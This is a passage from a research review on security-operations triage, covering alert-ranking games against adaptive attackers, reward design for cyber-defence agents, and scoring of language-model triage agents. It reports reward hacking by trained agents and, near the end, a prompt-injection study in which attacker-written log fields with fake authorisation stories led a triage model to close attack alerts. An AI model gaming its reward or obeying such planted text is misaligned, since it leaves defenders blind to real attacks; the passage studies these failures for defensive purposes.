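The intrusion experiment used alerts that Suricata, an open-source detection system, raised on the CICIDS2017 traffic. The fraud experiment used credit card transactions and a trained classifier. An extended version, *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), describes the set-up in more detail.

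| | Intrusion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Alert types in the game | 7 | 3 |
| Possible attacks | 7 | 3 |
| Average false alerts per half-hour | 91,800 | 96 |
| Typical number that analysts could read | 1,000 | 20 |
| Result for the learned policy | 50% better than an even split of the budget | Typically at least 25% better than every baseline |

In the intrusion experiment, following Suricata's built-in priorities did much worse than an even split. According to the extended version, two of the seven alert types had top priority and produced about 48,100 false alerts per half-hour, so a budget of 1,000 never reached the other five. Four of the seven attacks raised alerts only of those five types, so an attacker could use those attacks without any risk of detection, which probably explains the poor result.

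An even split also wastes effort, because some attacks are much easier to find than others. The password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type that also had about 7,200 false ones, so reading 30 alerts of that type at random would catch it about 99% of the time. A denial-of-service attack raised 24 alerts among about 4,000 false ones, and analysts would need to read about 116 to have a 50% chance of finding it.

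The fraud experiment used two earlier game-theoretic methods as baselines, which were too slow for the intrusion data. GAIN is the method of Laszka and colleagues. RIO, from *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), also limits how much of the budget each alert type can use. Both sometimes did worse than an even split. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the methods setting their order regardless of what is in the queue.

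These results support adapting to the queue in addition to randomising, but they come from small simulations. The false alerts in the intrusion experiment came from ten computers, with the counts multiplied by 100. The same learning method trained both the strongest attacker and the defender. A cleverer attacker might have done more damage, so the measured losses are not a worst case.

### Flooding the queue

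Tong and colleagues draw false alerts from a fixed distribution, so their attacker can't add harmless ones to hide an attack. If the attacker in the two-type example could trigger 200 extra type-A alerts a day, the loss per attack would rise from $14,286 to $25,000 even under the best policy. Under that policy, analysts would spend their whole budget on type A, catch half of the database attacks, and leave type B unread.

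In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested flooding against a learned system designed with the US Army Research Laboratory. The system decides each hour how many extra analysts to call in. The simulated SOC received about 1,919 alerts an hour and could normally inspect 1,920, so it had almost no spare capacity. It had a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections for each two-week period, and an average wait of more than four hours was considered unacceptable.

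They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that sent extra alerts to lengthen the queue.

| Attacker | Share of hours with an unacceptable wait |
|---|---|
| As many extra alerts as the SOC had extra inspections | None |
| 10% more | 22% |
| Alerts in multiples of 30, when the system expected multiples of 60 | 12% |

The SOC could add inspections only in blocks of 60, and the system's designers had assumed that attackers would also send alerts in blocks of 60. The attacker in the last row exploited this assumption by sending smaller batches. The system responded with disproportionately many inspections, which used up the reserve early. Shah and colleagues retrained the system against this attacker, following the double oracle idea. Average waits then stayed below two hours 95% of the time, and a further search found no harmful attack.

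Retraining fixed that mistake, but it can't make up for a lack of staff. Shah and colleagues also prove that, if analysts work at their normal rate, an attacker whose extra alerts outnumber the SOC's extra inspections by more than 4,800 can force a wait close to four hours under any policy.

Their objective also remains a proxy. It measures how long alerts wait and treats them all alike, so a SOC could meet it while failing to recognise the attack that the flood was meant to hide.

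### What later work has changed

Researchers have kept using the double-oracle loop while changing the learning method inside it. *SAC-AP* (2022) kept the alert-ranking game and replaced the algorithm that finds best responses. *CyGym* (2025) applied the loop to defending a whole simulated network, where the defender can act on any combination of devices, and added a way to search those combinations. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) sped up training by learning which actions are worth considering, without changing the loop. *PoolFlip* (2025) also trained defenders against an expanding set of attackers.

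This work makes larger games practical, though most of it has moved away from alert queues. Lin and colleagues contribute more to the objective. They set a hard limit on the probability of a false alarm and distinguish an attacker who sees where the sensors are from one who knows only the probability of each arrangement. Where they could check every option, their approximation for random strategies differed from the exact solution by less than 0.5% on average.

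Current triage research doesn't always include an attacker who responds. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a triage policy on recorded alerts and limits the share of benign escalations. That share was 0.000 for the learned policy, compared with 0.007 and 0.041 for two anomaly detectors. The limit is useful for reducing wasted work, but the attackers behind recorded alerts cannot react to a new policy.

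### How much the assumptions matter

The attacker in these games knows the defender's probabilities but not the result of the random draw. If the attacker in the two-type example could learn which type analysts would read that day, the defender would lose an average of $28,571 with the random policy, but only $20,000 by always reading type A. Tong and colleagues suggest making the draw after all the alerts for the round have arrived, when it is too late for the attacker to respond.

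Many attackers know much less than this. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) includes attackers with no reliable knowledge of the defence, and suggests that a defender can keep them ignorant through deception or by changing the network. Even an attacker who knows the probabilities may struggle to find the best attack. Lin and colleagues show that in their game, this is NP-hard against a random defence but easy against a fixed one.

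The loss estimates are harder to defend. Tong and colleagues took them from a standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, which doesn't measure what a particular machine is worth to its organisation. Suppose the laptop attack does $40,000 of damage, but the SOC sets its probabilities as if it did $20,000. The attacker can then cause an average loss of $28,571, compared with $22,222 under the right probabilities. Tong and colleagues found that misjudging the attack budget worsened results by only about 5% in the intrusion experiment and under 10% in the fraud one, but they left errors in the other quantities for future work.

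The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's motives as precisely. In the two-type example, neither attack causes an average loss above $14,286, so the limit holds whatever the attacker wants, provided the list of attacks is complete. CICIDS2017 has eight classes of attack, and Tong and colleagues removed the one that raised no alerts, because no ranking can catch it. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses outdated lists with a method that first learns how attackers could use new capabilities and then retrains the defender. Someone still has to add those capabilities to the simulation.

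All of these alert-ranking games also assume that analysts who read a real alert have some chance of recognising it, and Tong and colleagues assume that they always do. The analysts in CISA's red-team exercise, however, dismissed real alerts they had read. If analysts recognised only 80% of the real alerts they read, the random policy in the example would catch 57% of database attacks instead of 71%.

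### When planning for the worst case costs too much

A policy that protects against the best-informed attacker may do badly against ordinary ones. Suppose that 90% of attackers who ignore the ranking go after the database and 10% go after the laptop. The average loss per attack is then:

| Policy | Attackers who ignore the ranking | Attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Always read type A | $2,000 | $20,000 |
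| Random, with probability 5/7 for type A | $14,286 | $14,286 |

The random policy leads to lower losses overall only if more than about 68% of attacks come from attackers who adapt. If the other attackers chose the database and the laptop equally often, the threshold would be 43%. A SOC that mostly faces automated or careless attacks may therefore do better with a fixed ranking, even though an informed attacker could exploit it.

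The fraud experiment shows a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. RIO did 7% better than the learned policy against an attacker who simply chose the most rewarding attacks within their budget. An attacker who planned around RIO could make its results nearly 21% worse, while the learned policy still performed well. In the extended version, RIO's advantage is 8% with a small defence budget and 13% with a large one. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), however, warns that assuming an attacker follows a simple rule can greatly increase the defender's losses when the attacker can switch between routes.

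A SOC could plan for a mixture of attackers instead of choosing one extreme. Laszka and colleagues suggested this as future work in 2017. *VCAO* (2026), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities, assigns probabilities to advanced attackers, opportunists and insiders. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) goes further and studies games in which players have mistaken models of the situation.

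It is hard to estimate how many attackers adapt. In the two-type example, a SOC that always reads type A would never catch a laptop attack, so it would see no sign in its records that anyone had adapted. Reading 57 randomly chosen type-B alerts a day would reveal about 29% of those attacks, so the SOC has reason to read some low-ranked alerts even if it keeps its ranking mostly fixed.

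## Reward functions for agents that defend a simulated network

In the alert-ranking games, the defender only chooses which alerts to read. An autonomous cyber-defence agent also acts on the network, for instance by restoring a compromised machine to a clean state. Researchers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator, because an agent has to make many mistakes to learn.

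At every step, the agent observes the network (for example, which machines show signs of compromise), chooses an action and gets a reward. The rewards add up over an episode, or one run of the simulation, with later ones counting slightly less. A *dense* reward function adds up many small rewards and penalties at every step. A *sparse* one gives a reward only in a few states tied to the goal, such as a network with no compromised machines.

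### What Yawning Titan pays for

Reward functions normally penalize defensive actions. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (2023), Nyberg and Johnson explain that an agent rewarded only for protecting its targets could get the best score by shutting off access to the whole system, which would also lock out its users. In their simulator, the agent loses 1 point at every step for each active defense, and a larger number of points once for each target the attacker takes.

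Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator developed with support from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), has a more detailed price list. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, give some of its terms:

| Action or state | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a node | 0 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability, or make a node safe | −0.5 |
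| Restore a node | −1 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 |
| Isolate a node | −10 |
| More than 30% of nodes compromised | −1 per compromised node |
| Vulnerability reduced | +4 × the reduction |

The list omits some of the full function's rewards and conditions. Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* also includes optional rewards for how a game ends, which are zero by default.

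When 15 of a network's 50 nodes are compromised, the share is exactly 30%, so the penalty for compromise doesn't apply and an agent earns 0.5 points for each step it does nothing. If the attacker went no further, the agent would earn 50 points over 100 idle steps. If a 16th node were compromised, the reward for an idle step would fall from +0.5 to −15.5.

If the attacker keeps going, the agent eventually has to act, but it gains no points by acting early. Each time it leaves a node to the attacker, it avoids the 1-point penalty for a restoration and earns 0.5 points for an idle step. Under these terms alone, the best policy is to let 15 nodes fall, nearly a third of the network, before restoring any. This scores 22.5 points more than restoring each node as soon as it falls.

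Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear justification for their sizes. They didn't train agents on this function, so the calculation shows which behavior the function would reward, but an agent might learn something different.

### Why designers write faulty rewards

Designers seldom derive such numbers from the goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had reached their latest reward function by trial and error. They also watched 30 people trained in the field, mostly graduate students, write a reward function for a simple game. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry.

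Each participant had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. More than half (53%) chose numbers for which the best policy was wrong in at least one arrangement of the food and water. One participant set these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | +0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | +1 |

This participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than eating. But the agent adds up its rewards over 200 steps, so its best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 points a step while hungry. Yawning Titan's reward for doing nothing has the same weakness, because the agent can collect it at every step while the attacker holds part of the network.

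Most participants (83%) ranked how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Nearly all of them (97%) added extra incentives, although every available algorithm could have learned the game from a sparse reward.

A reward can also suit one learning method and fail with another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with the same reward and two discount factors, which set the weight given to later rewards. The agents spent more than 86,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but fewer than 21,000 when it was 0.99.

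These results all come from one small game. They are still a reason for caution when a study compares reward functions using one algorithm and one group of settings, because the ranking may not hold with other algorithms or settings.

### A score that doesn't depend on the reward

Agents trained on different reward functions can't be compared by the rewards they receive, because each function has its own scale. Bates and colleagues therefore compare agents by counting compromised nodes.

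They also correct for a quirk of timing. Suppose a step begins with two compromised nodes. The attacker takes a third, and the defender restores one before the step ends. A reward calculated at the end of the step registers only two. The new score takes the larger of the two counts,

score = max(nodes compromised during the step, nodes compromised at its end),

which here is 3. Lower scores are better, and the published figures are averages over all steps.

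*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) is an earlier version of the 2026 study and compared three reward functions. The 2026 study uses five and adds a second simulator. Many of its Yawning Titan figures are the 2025 figures with the sign reversed, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

In both papers, the nodes form a line and the attacker enters at a fixed point. At each step, the attacker attacks with 90% probability and otherwise does nothing. Its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network or restore a node. In some experiments, it can also place a decoy, which can stop an attack before it reaches a real node.

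In their 2026 study, Bates and colleagues used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes and three orders of play: attacker first, defender first, or a mixed order in which the attacker sometimes acts twice in a row. They trained 25 agents for each combination and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The main results come from agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The averages below cover all network sizes and orders of play, with decoys available.

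| Reward function | Reward per step | Average compromised nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, plus a charge for most actions | 6.21 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 |

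Agents rewarded for a clean network had fewer than half as many compromised nodes as those with dense rewards, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups don't overlap. The complex dense reward is a simplified version of the rewards in common simulators. It subtracts 0.5 for restoring a node and 0.25 for a decoy, and it has no 30% allowance.

Sparsity alone didn't help, however. When the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse negative reward earned an average of 0.0, the highest score their reward allowed, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes. This is a plain case of reward hacking, in which the agents learned to avoid total compromise because nothing else affected their reward. An agent that always gave up 49 of 50 nodes would score higher under this reward than one that kept the network clean but lost all of it once in a thousand episodes. Agents also have less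 to learn from as they improve, since total compromise becomes rarer.

Dense rewards could also be misleading. Agents with the dense negative reward scored better on average when the attacker moved first (−493) than when the defender did (−533), even though the attacker held more nodes when it moved first (4.1 against 3.0).

### When the dense reward does better

The averages hide large differences between orders of play. These are the scores for 50 nodes:

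| Reward function | Attacker first | Defender first | Defender first, no decoys | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 14.31 | 18.04 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 12.68 | 26.98 |
| Complex dense negative | 10.05 | 6.71 | 8.77 | 31.44 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 | 8.42 | 8.30 | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 | 24.33 | 26.48 | 33.10 |

If the attacker moves first, no defender can score better than 0.9, because the attacker takes a node in 90% of steps before the defender can respond. All 25 agents trained with each of the two rewards for a clean network reached that score, but none of the agents trained with dense rewards did.

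The ranking reverses when the defender moves first and has no decoys. The attacker then has the last move, so a step can end with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing. Bates and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that this has a 10% chance of happening at each step, so the agent rarely receives the reward it is supposed to learn from. A dense reward still differs between two compromised nodes and twenty. Decoys solve the problem because they let the defender stop the attack in advance.

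The mixed order is the most realistic of the three, and agents do badly in it with every reward. Even with the reward that has the best average, more than a third of the nodes are compromised. But results varied greatly between training runs. The best agent trained with each of the two rewards for a clean network averaged 0.94 compromised nodes, while the best agents trained with dense rewards averaged more than 27. A developer who can train 25 agents and test them all may therefore gain much more from a sparse reward than the averages would lead them to expect.

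### A faulty reward or a failure to learn

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents towards worse solutions. Their Yawning Titan results also fit a simpler explanation, that the dense rewards favoured a good policy but the agents failed to find it.

When the attacker moved first, the agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored a node at every step and ended every step with a clean network. The agents trained on the two dense rewards did worse than this policy even by their own rewards. The policy would have scored a perfect 0 under the dense negative reward, but the agents trained on that reward averaged −493. Under the complex dense reward, the policy would have lost 50 points for its 100 restorations, while the agents trained on that reward averaged −658.

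Better training might fix a failure to learn, but if the reward is faulty, it would only make the agent better at pursuing that reward. Bates and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library and did not search for better ones. They found that the scale of the reward could interfere with learning. In that library's version of PPO, two parts of the agent share a limit on how much they can change at once. Adding a constant to the sparse positive reward, which shouldn't affect the best policy, could use up much of that limit and make learning ineffective. After they separated the two parts and adjusted some settings, the shifted rewards worked about as well as the original on the ten-node network. They don't report repeating the dense-reward experiments with the modified algorithm.

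The ranking also depended on the algorithm. With DQN, another standard algorithm, the two rewards for a clean network again had the best averages, at 1.12 and 1.48, compared with 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense rewards. But when the defender moved first, the dense negative reward did best, with 0.77 compromised nodes compared with 1.25 and 2.12. The 2026 paper's claim that sparse rewards always came first with DQN is therefore too strong.

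Bates and colleagues rewrote the dense negative reward as a positive reward for every clean node. On a ten-node network it performed much like the original, so the sign of the reward was not the main cause of the difference in performance. The results are good evidence that a reward for a clean network was easier to learn from in this simulator, at least when the agent could reach that state often. They are weaker evidence that penalising each compromised node gives the agent the wrong goal.

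### CAGE 2: which machines matter most

The second simulator, CAGE 2, comes from a public competition and contains 13 machines in three groups. An attacker has to move from ordinary users' machines to the enterprise machines and then to an operational server, the final target. The agent has 145 possible actions. Bates and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a faster version with several bugs removed.

CAGE 2's standard reward is dense. It subtracts 0.1 points for each step that a user machine is compromised, 1 for an enterprise machine or the operational server, and 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server. Restoring a machine subtracts 1 point. Considering only these direct penalties, restoring a user machine increases the total reward only if the machine would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten steps. But the attacker needs a user machine to reach the rest of the network, so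 leaving one compromised can lead to much larger penalties later.

The agents' behaviour fits those reward values. Agents trained on the standard reward restored enterprise machines 57 times per episode and user machines 16 times. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward, which in this simulator gives 1 point when the attacker is confined to the user group and no machine is compromised, restored enterprise machines 3 times per episode and user machines 63 times.

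| Average per 100-step episode | Sparse positive | Standard dense |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that disrupted the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Restorations | 66 | 86 |

The attacker rarely got beyond the user machines with the sparse reward. With the standard reward, it often controlled enterprise machines and sometimes the operational server, but it almost never disrupted the server.

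Which agent is better depends on how much harm each type of event does. Per episode, the agent trained with the sparse reward prevented about 20.5 cases of privileged access to enterprise machines but allowed 0.25 more disruptive attacks on the operational server. If only those two outcomes are counted, it is the better choice when one such attack does less harm than about 82 cases of privileged access. That might be true for an office network, but perhaps not for a power company whose operational server controls the electricity supply.

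Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse reward because user machines have the fewest privileges and matter least to operations. They suggest that the standard agents may have given up the enterprise machines to keep the attacker "stuck" near the target, which they consider untenable on a real network. But those agents were protecting the asset that CAGE 2's designers had valued most.

The overall score was 1.29 compromised machines for the sparse positive reward and 1.41 for the standard one, with overlapping confidence intervals, so it doesn't settle the question. It also counts every machine equally, so it doesn't reflect that the two agents lost different machines. In the worst 5% of cases, the standard reward did better, with 2.02 compromised machines against 3.11 for the sparse positive reward.

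Results were also mixed under CAGE 2's own reward. The sparse positive agents had the better median, at −0.97 per step against −1.09, but the worse mean, at −1.37 against −0.99. Bates and colleagues attribute the lower mean to occasional attacks on the operational server. Those attacks don't explain the whole difference, because 0.28 attacks per episode at 10 points each subtract less than 3 points, while the means differ by 38 points per episode. The published figures don't explain the rest, so the count of 0.28 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

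Penalising the attacks directly did not prevent them either. The sparse positive-negative reward subtracts a point for each attack on the operational server, but agents trained on it allowed 2.56 attacks per episode. Agents trained only with a penalty for these attacks allowed 4.93, the most of any group. These agents also scored poorly on their own reward, which again suggests a problem with learning.

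### Adding hints without changing the best policy

A designer may still want to guide an agent that would rarely reach a sparse reward by chance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

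F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

Suppose the potential is minus the number of compromised nodes, and γ is 0.99. If the attacker takes a third node, the extra reward is 0.99 × (−3) − (−2), or −0.97. If the agent restores that node at the next step, it receives 0.99 × (−2) − (−3), or 1.02, which is worth about 1.01 after discounting. The two steps together add about 0.04, the same as if the count had stayed at two, so the agent gains nothing by letting a node fall and then restoring it.

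A simple bonus of 1 point for each restoration would reward the agent every time it repeated that cycle. A well-known experiment in the 1990s had the same problem: an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't change the starting state s₀. In a task without an end, the other term shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded. After 100 steps with γ at 0.99, it still has 37% of its weight, so a designer using fixed episodes should set the potential to zero at the end.

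Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary if the guarantee is to hold in every environment. Unless the designer can make further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may let a worse policy earn the most reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping affects learning in the same way as using the potential to set the agent's initial estimates of how valuable its actions are. The hints therefore give the agent a head start without changing its goal.

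Reward shaping that preserves the best policy can't correct a reward that sets the wrong goal. Shaping the sparse negative reward might speed up learning, but the best policy still wouldn't need to save more than one node. Training also may not find the best policy, even when shaping preserves it.

The dense rewards in the 2026 study don't have this form, because they penalize every step that a node stays compromised and those penalties don't cancel. The study therefore can't show whether a sparse reward with potential-based hints would do better than a sparse reward alone. The case with no decoys would be a good place to test this, since agents there rarely saw a clean network. Bates and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether designers can construct a suitable potential when the agent sees only part of the network's state.

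### From the simulator to a working network

Hicks and colleagues drew up guidelines from an online workshop in November 2025 with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They advise designers to keep the reward simple and to justify each part of it by the defensive goal. They prefer sparse rewards, provided the agent can reach the rewarded states. If those states are hard to reach on a large network, they suggest starting on a small one and enlarging it during training. The advice is sensible, but it isn't independent support for the 2026 results, because Hicks and Bates helped write both papers.

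The guidelines also warn against "magic" observations, which give an agent information that a real defender wouldn't have. Their example is a list of compromised machines, which a SOC has to infer from alerts. The Yawning Titan agents received such a list.

Nyberg and Johnson tested agents with less reliable information. Their simulated detection system missed some attacks and reported others that hadn't happened. They compared learned policies with a simple rule that activated a defence whenever the system reported an attack on something that the defence protected. The learned policies scored an average of −50 over 15 combinations of error rates, compared with −73 for the rule, and handled missed attacks much better. However, Nyberg and Johnson trained a separate policy for each combination, so they didn't test any policy on error rates it hadn't been trained on.

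The advantage also disappeared in larger simulations. In a further experiment on networks with between 20 and 80 possible attack steps, the rule did better at every size above 20. Nyberg and Johnson suggest several reasons. One is that they used the same training settings for every size. Another is that their agents chose actions partly at random and couldn't switch a defence off, so in a long episode an agent could end up activating every defence even if the attacker did nothing.

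Agents trained with sparse rewards may also take unnecessary defensive actions. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulating ordinary users, because otherwise an agent may learn to stop attacks in ways that seriously disrupt normal work. Bates and colleagues report that agents trained with sparse rewards used costly actions sparingly, even though the rewards did not penalise those actions. In MiniCAGE, these agents made 66 restorations per episode instead of 86. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse positive reward restored a node at all 100 steps, while agents with the complex dense reward did so at 81. If every restoration took a machine out of service, users might prefer the agent with the worse score, because the score is a proxy for security and leaves out the disruption that defence causes.

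Another limit is that every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent can begin earning a sparse reward almost immediately. Bates and colleagues believe this partly explains why sparse rewards work so well here, and don't claim that they are better in general. On a real network, an intruder may be present for months before anyone installs the agent. Training for that would have to start from a compromised network, where the agent might take a long time to reach its first reward. The simulated attackers also follow fixed strategies and take turns with the agent, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the agent's habits and act at any time.

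The score depends on the simulator's complete record of which nodes were compromised and when. A developer can use the score to compare agents before deployment, but a SOC has no such record for a working network.

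## Objectives for language-model triage agents

A language-model triage agent has to find its own evidence in the logs, so its objective has to cover how thoroughly it searches them as well as what it concludes.

### How an agent investigates an alert

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as a log search, and returns the results to the model as text. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests several designs on ALERT-BENCH, a set of 1,247 alerts that come with a searchable SIEM. The agent starts with one alert. It can retrieve other alerts from the same machine, search for a user name or network address, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes. After each result, it either searches again or makes a final decision to escalate or dismiss the alert, with a written justification.

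One alert reported a successful login to a mail account. An agent found seven successful logins to that account within three minutes, all from one address, and concluded that they were an attack. A second agent saw the records but not the first agent's reasoning. It objected that the address was internal and no login had failed, so the pattern fitted a mail program reconnecting. A judging agent agreed and correctly dismissed the alert.

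### Where the objective enters

The developer's instructions define what counts as a reason to escalate, and a SOC can add its own written criteria. Fine-tuning trains the model further on worked examples so that it learns to imitate them, which has the same weaknesses as learning from analysts' verdicts. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that a grader marks as right. The buyer may add a target, such as the share of alerts the agent closes without a human.

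*CORTEX* relies on written criteria. One agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, other agents gather the evidence that each workflow needs, and a final agent combines the results. These are some of the conditions for escalating:

| Kind of alert | Condition |
|---|---|
| Logins from distant places | More than 500 miles apart, in too short a time to travel |
| Unusual login to an online service | At least three abnormal signals |
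| New user account | The account receives elevated privileges |
| Command run on a machine | An administrator runs malicious code |

A SOC can easily check and change such criteria, but each is a proxy. An attacker who sets off only two abnormal signals stays below the limit for unusual logins. Taken literally, the last condition doesn't cover malicious code that an ordinary user runs.

The system escalates an alert if any workflow flags it for escalation, which protects against a miss by one workflow but increases false alarms. If three workflows checked every alert and each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, independently of the others, the system would escalate about 14% of harmless alerts.

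On recorded investigations from production SOCs, CORTEX had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45. *CORTEX* also reports that a "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but defines it by alerts that a system wrongly judged to need no action. Read literally, this definition measures missed attacks rather than false alarms.

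Fine-tuning can also set how much an agent writes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, describe AIDR, which assigns a risk level and a threat type to a fixed alert without searching any logs. Long written reasoning tends to improve a model's answers but slows it down, so they built training examples with short reasoning:

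1. A language model writes an explanation of 10 to 15 steps for each labelled alert.
2. For each step, the developers compute how strongly the model's probability for the recorded label responds to small changes in that step.
3. They keep the steps with the most influence per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), usually three to five, and check that the probability hasn't fallen much.
4. They fine-tune models to write the short explanation and then the label.

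AIDR gave the right risk level for 94.2% of alerts, compared with 90.1% for a model trained to reason at length, and took 2.3 seconds instead of 3.9. Its other gains are less certain. Zhao and colleagues claim in their abstract that it used 68% fewer tokens, but their results table shows a reduction of 29%. They also give two different accuracies, 85.3% and 89.1%, for what appears to be the same model trained without the short reasoning, so that reasoning could have improved accuracy by about nine percentage points or about five.

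The method selects steps for their influence on the recorded label, without testing whether they are true or whether an analyst would need them to check the verdict. If the label is wrong, the method will pick the most persuasive reasons for the wrong answer.

### Scoring the verdict

An agent that closes every alert in the loose queue unread is right 92% of the time but misses every attack. Real agents can also have high accuracy while missing many attacks. The best of the five standard designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested was right on about 93% of alerts but dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts.

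Grading missed attacks and false alarms separately exposes an agent that closes every alert. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) does this for an incident-response agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The benchmark measures the share of attacks the agent escalates and the share of harmless alerts it dismisses, then combines them into a score that gives more weight to attacks and is zero for any agent that always gives the same verdict.

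Even when a score counts both kinds of error, an agent can reach the right verdict without investigating if it has learned that a certain kind of alert is usually real. This is easy on ALERT-BENCH, where two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An agent that escalated every alert from those two rules and no others would get an F1 score of 0.989 without a single search. No agent in the study scored that high, so a high verdict score on this benchmark is weak evidence of good investigation.

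### Scoring the evidence

*DiagChain* (2026) describes how recent security benchmarks have begun to score evidence, choice of tools and intermediate progress as well as final accuracy. Begimher and colleagues want to catch "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert as if it were a finding. Security engineers listed the facts that a good investigation of each case should uncover and marked those that weren't in the alert. The AWS agent escalated 97.1% of attacks but found only 41.9% of the marked facts in attack cases, a gap that a score based only on verdicts would not show.

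This evidence score is the share of expected facts found in the agent's report. A program compares each expected fact with every claim in the report and counts a match if enough words appear in the same order. The score doesn't penalise false or irrelevant claims, so an agent could raise it by making many claims.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft and academic researchers, tests agents on 57 tables of logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. The researchers drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, machines and files it involved. For each question, the agent starts from one alert and must find something connected to another, such as an account identifier. It has to work out which tables to query and how to get from one alert to the other.

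A correct answer earns 1. An incorrect answer earns partial credit for each intermediate finding it mentions. The finding just before the answer earns 0.4, and each earlier one earns 0.4 times as much as the one after it. An agent that names the last two intermediate findings but not the answer scores 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56.

Partial credit distinguishes an agent that nearly solved the case from one that got nowhere, but an agent trained on it could learn to list everything suspicious it had seen. Naming the last three intermediate findings earns 0.624 even if the answer is wrong, which is more than the 0.606 averaged by the best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5. Wu and colleagues don't report that any model listed findings indiscriminately, and they tested the models without training them on the reward.

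Checking that the answer appeared in the logs is also insufficient, because an agent may retrieve fifty rows and pick the right one for a bad reason. *CT0* (2026) used 84 ExCyTIn-Bench questions and required exact answers. Every correct answer from its model also appeared in a query result, but *CT0* notes that this doesn't prove the reasoning was sound.

Attackers can also write some of the evidence an agent reads. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested an attacker that controlled a few fields, such as a command line or the stated reason for using a privilege, and saw only whether the agent closed the alert. Direct orders to the model rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool. One small model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any such text. The attacker got it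 to close 56% of the others within eight attempts. Rewarding an agent for citing real log entries doesn't prevent this, because the cover story appears in a real log entry.

### Scoring the steps

A grader can instead score each search or question during the investigation. This gives a learning agent feedback long before the verdict, like the dense rewards in network simulators.

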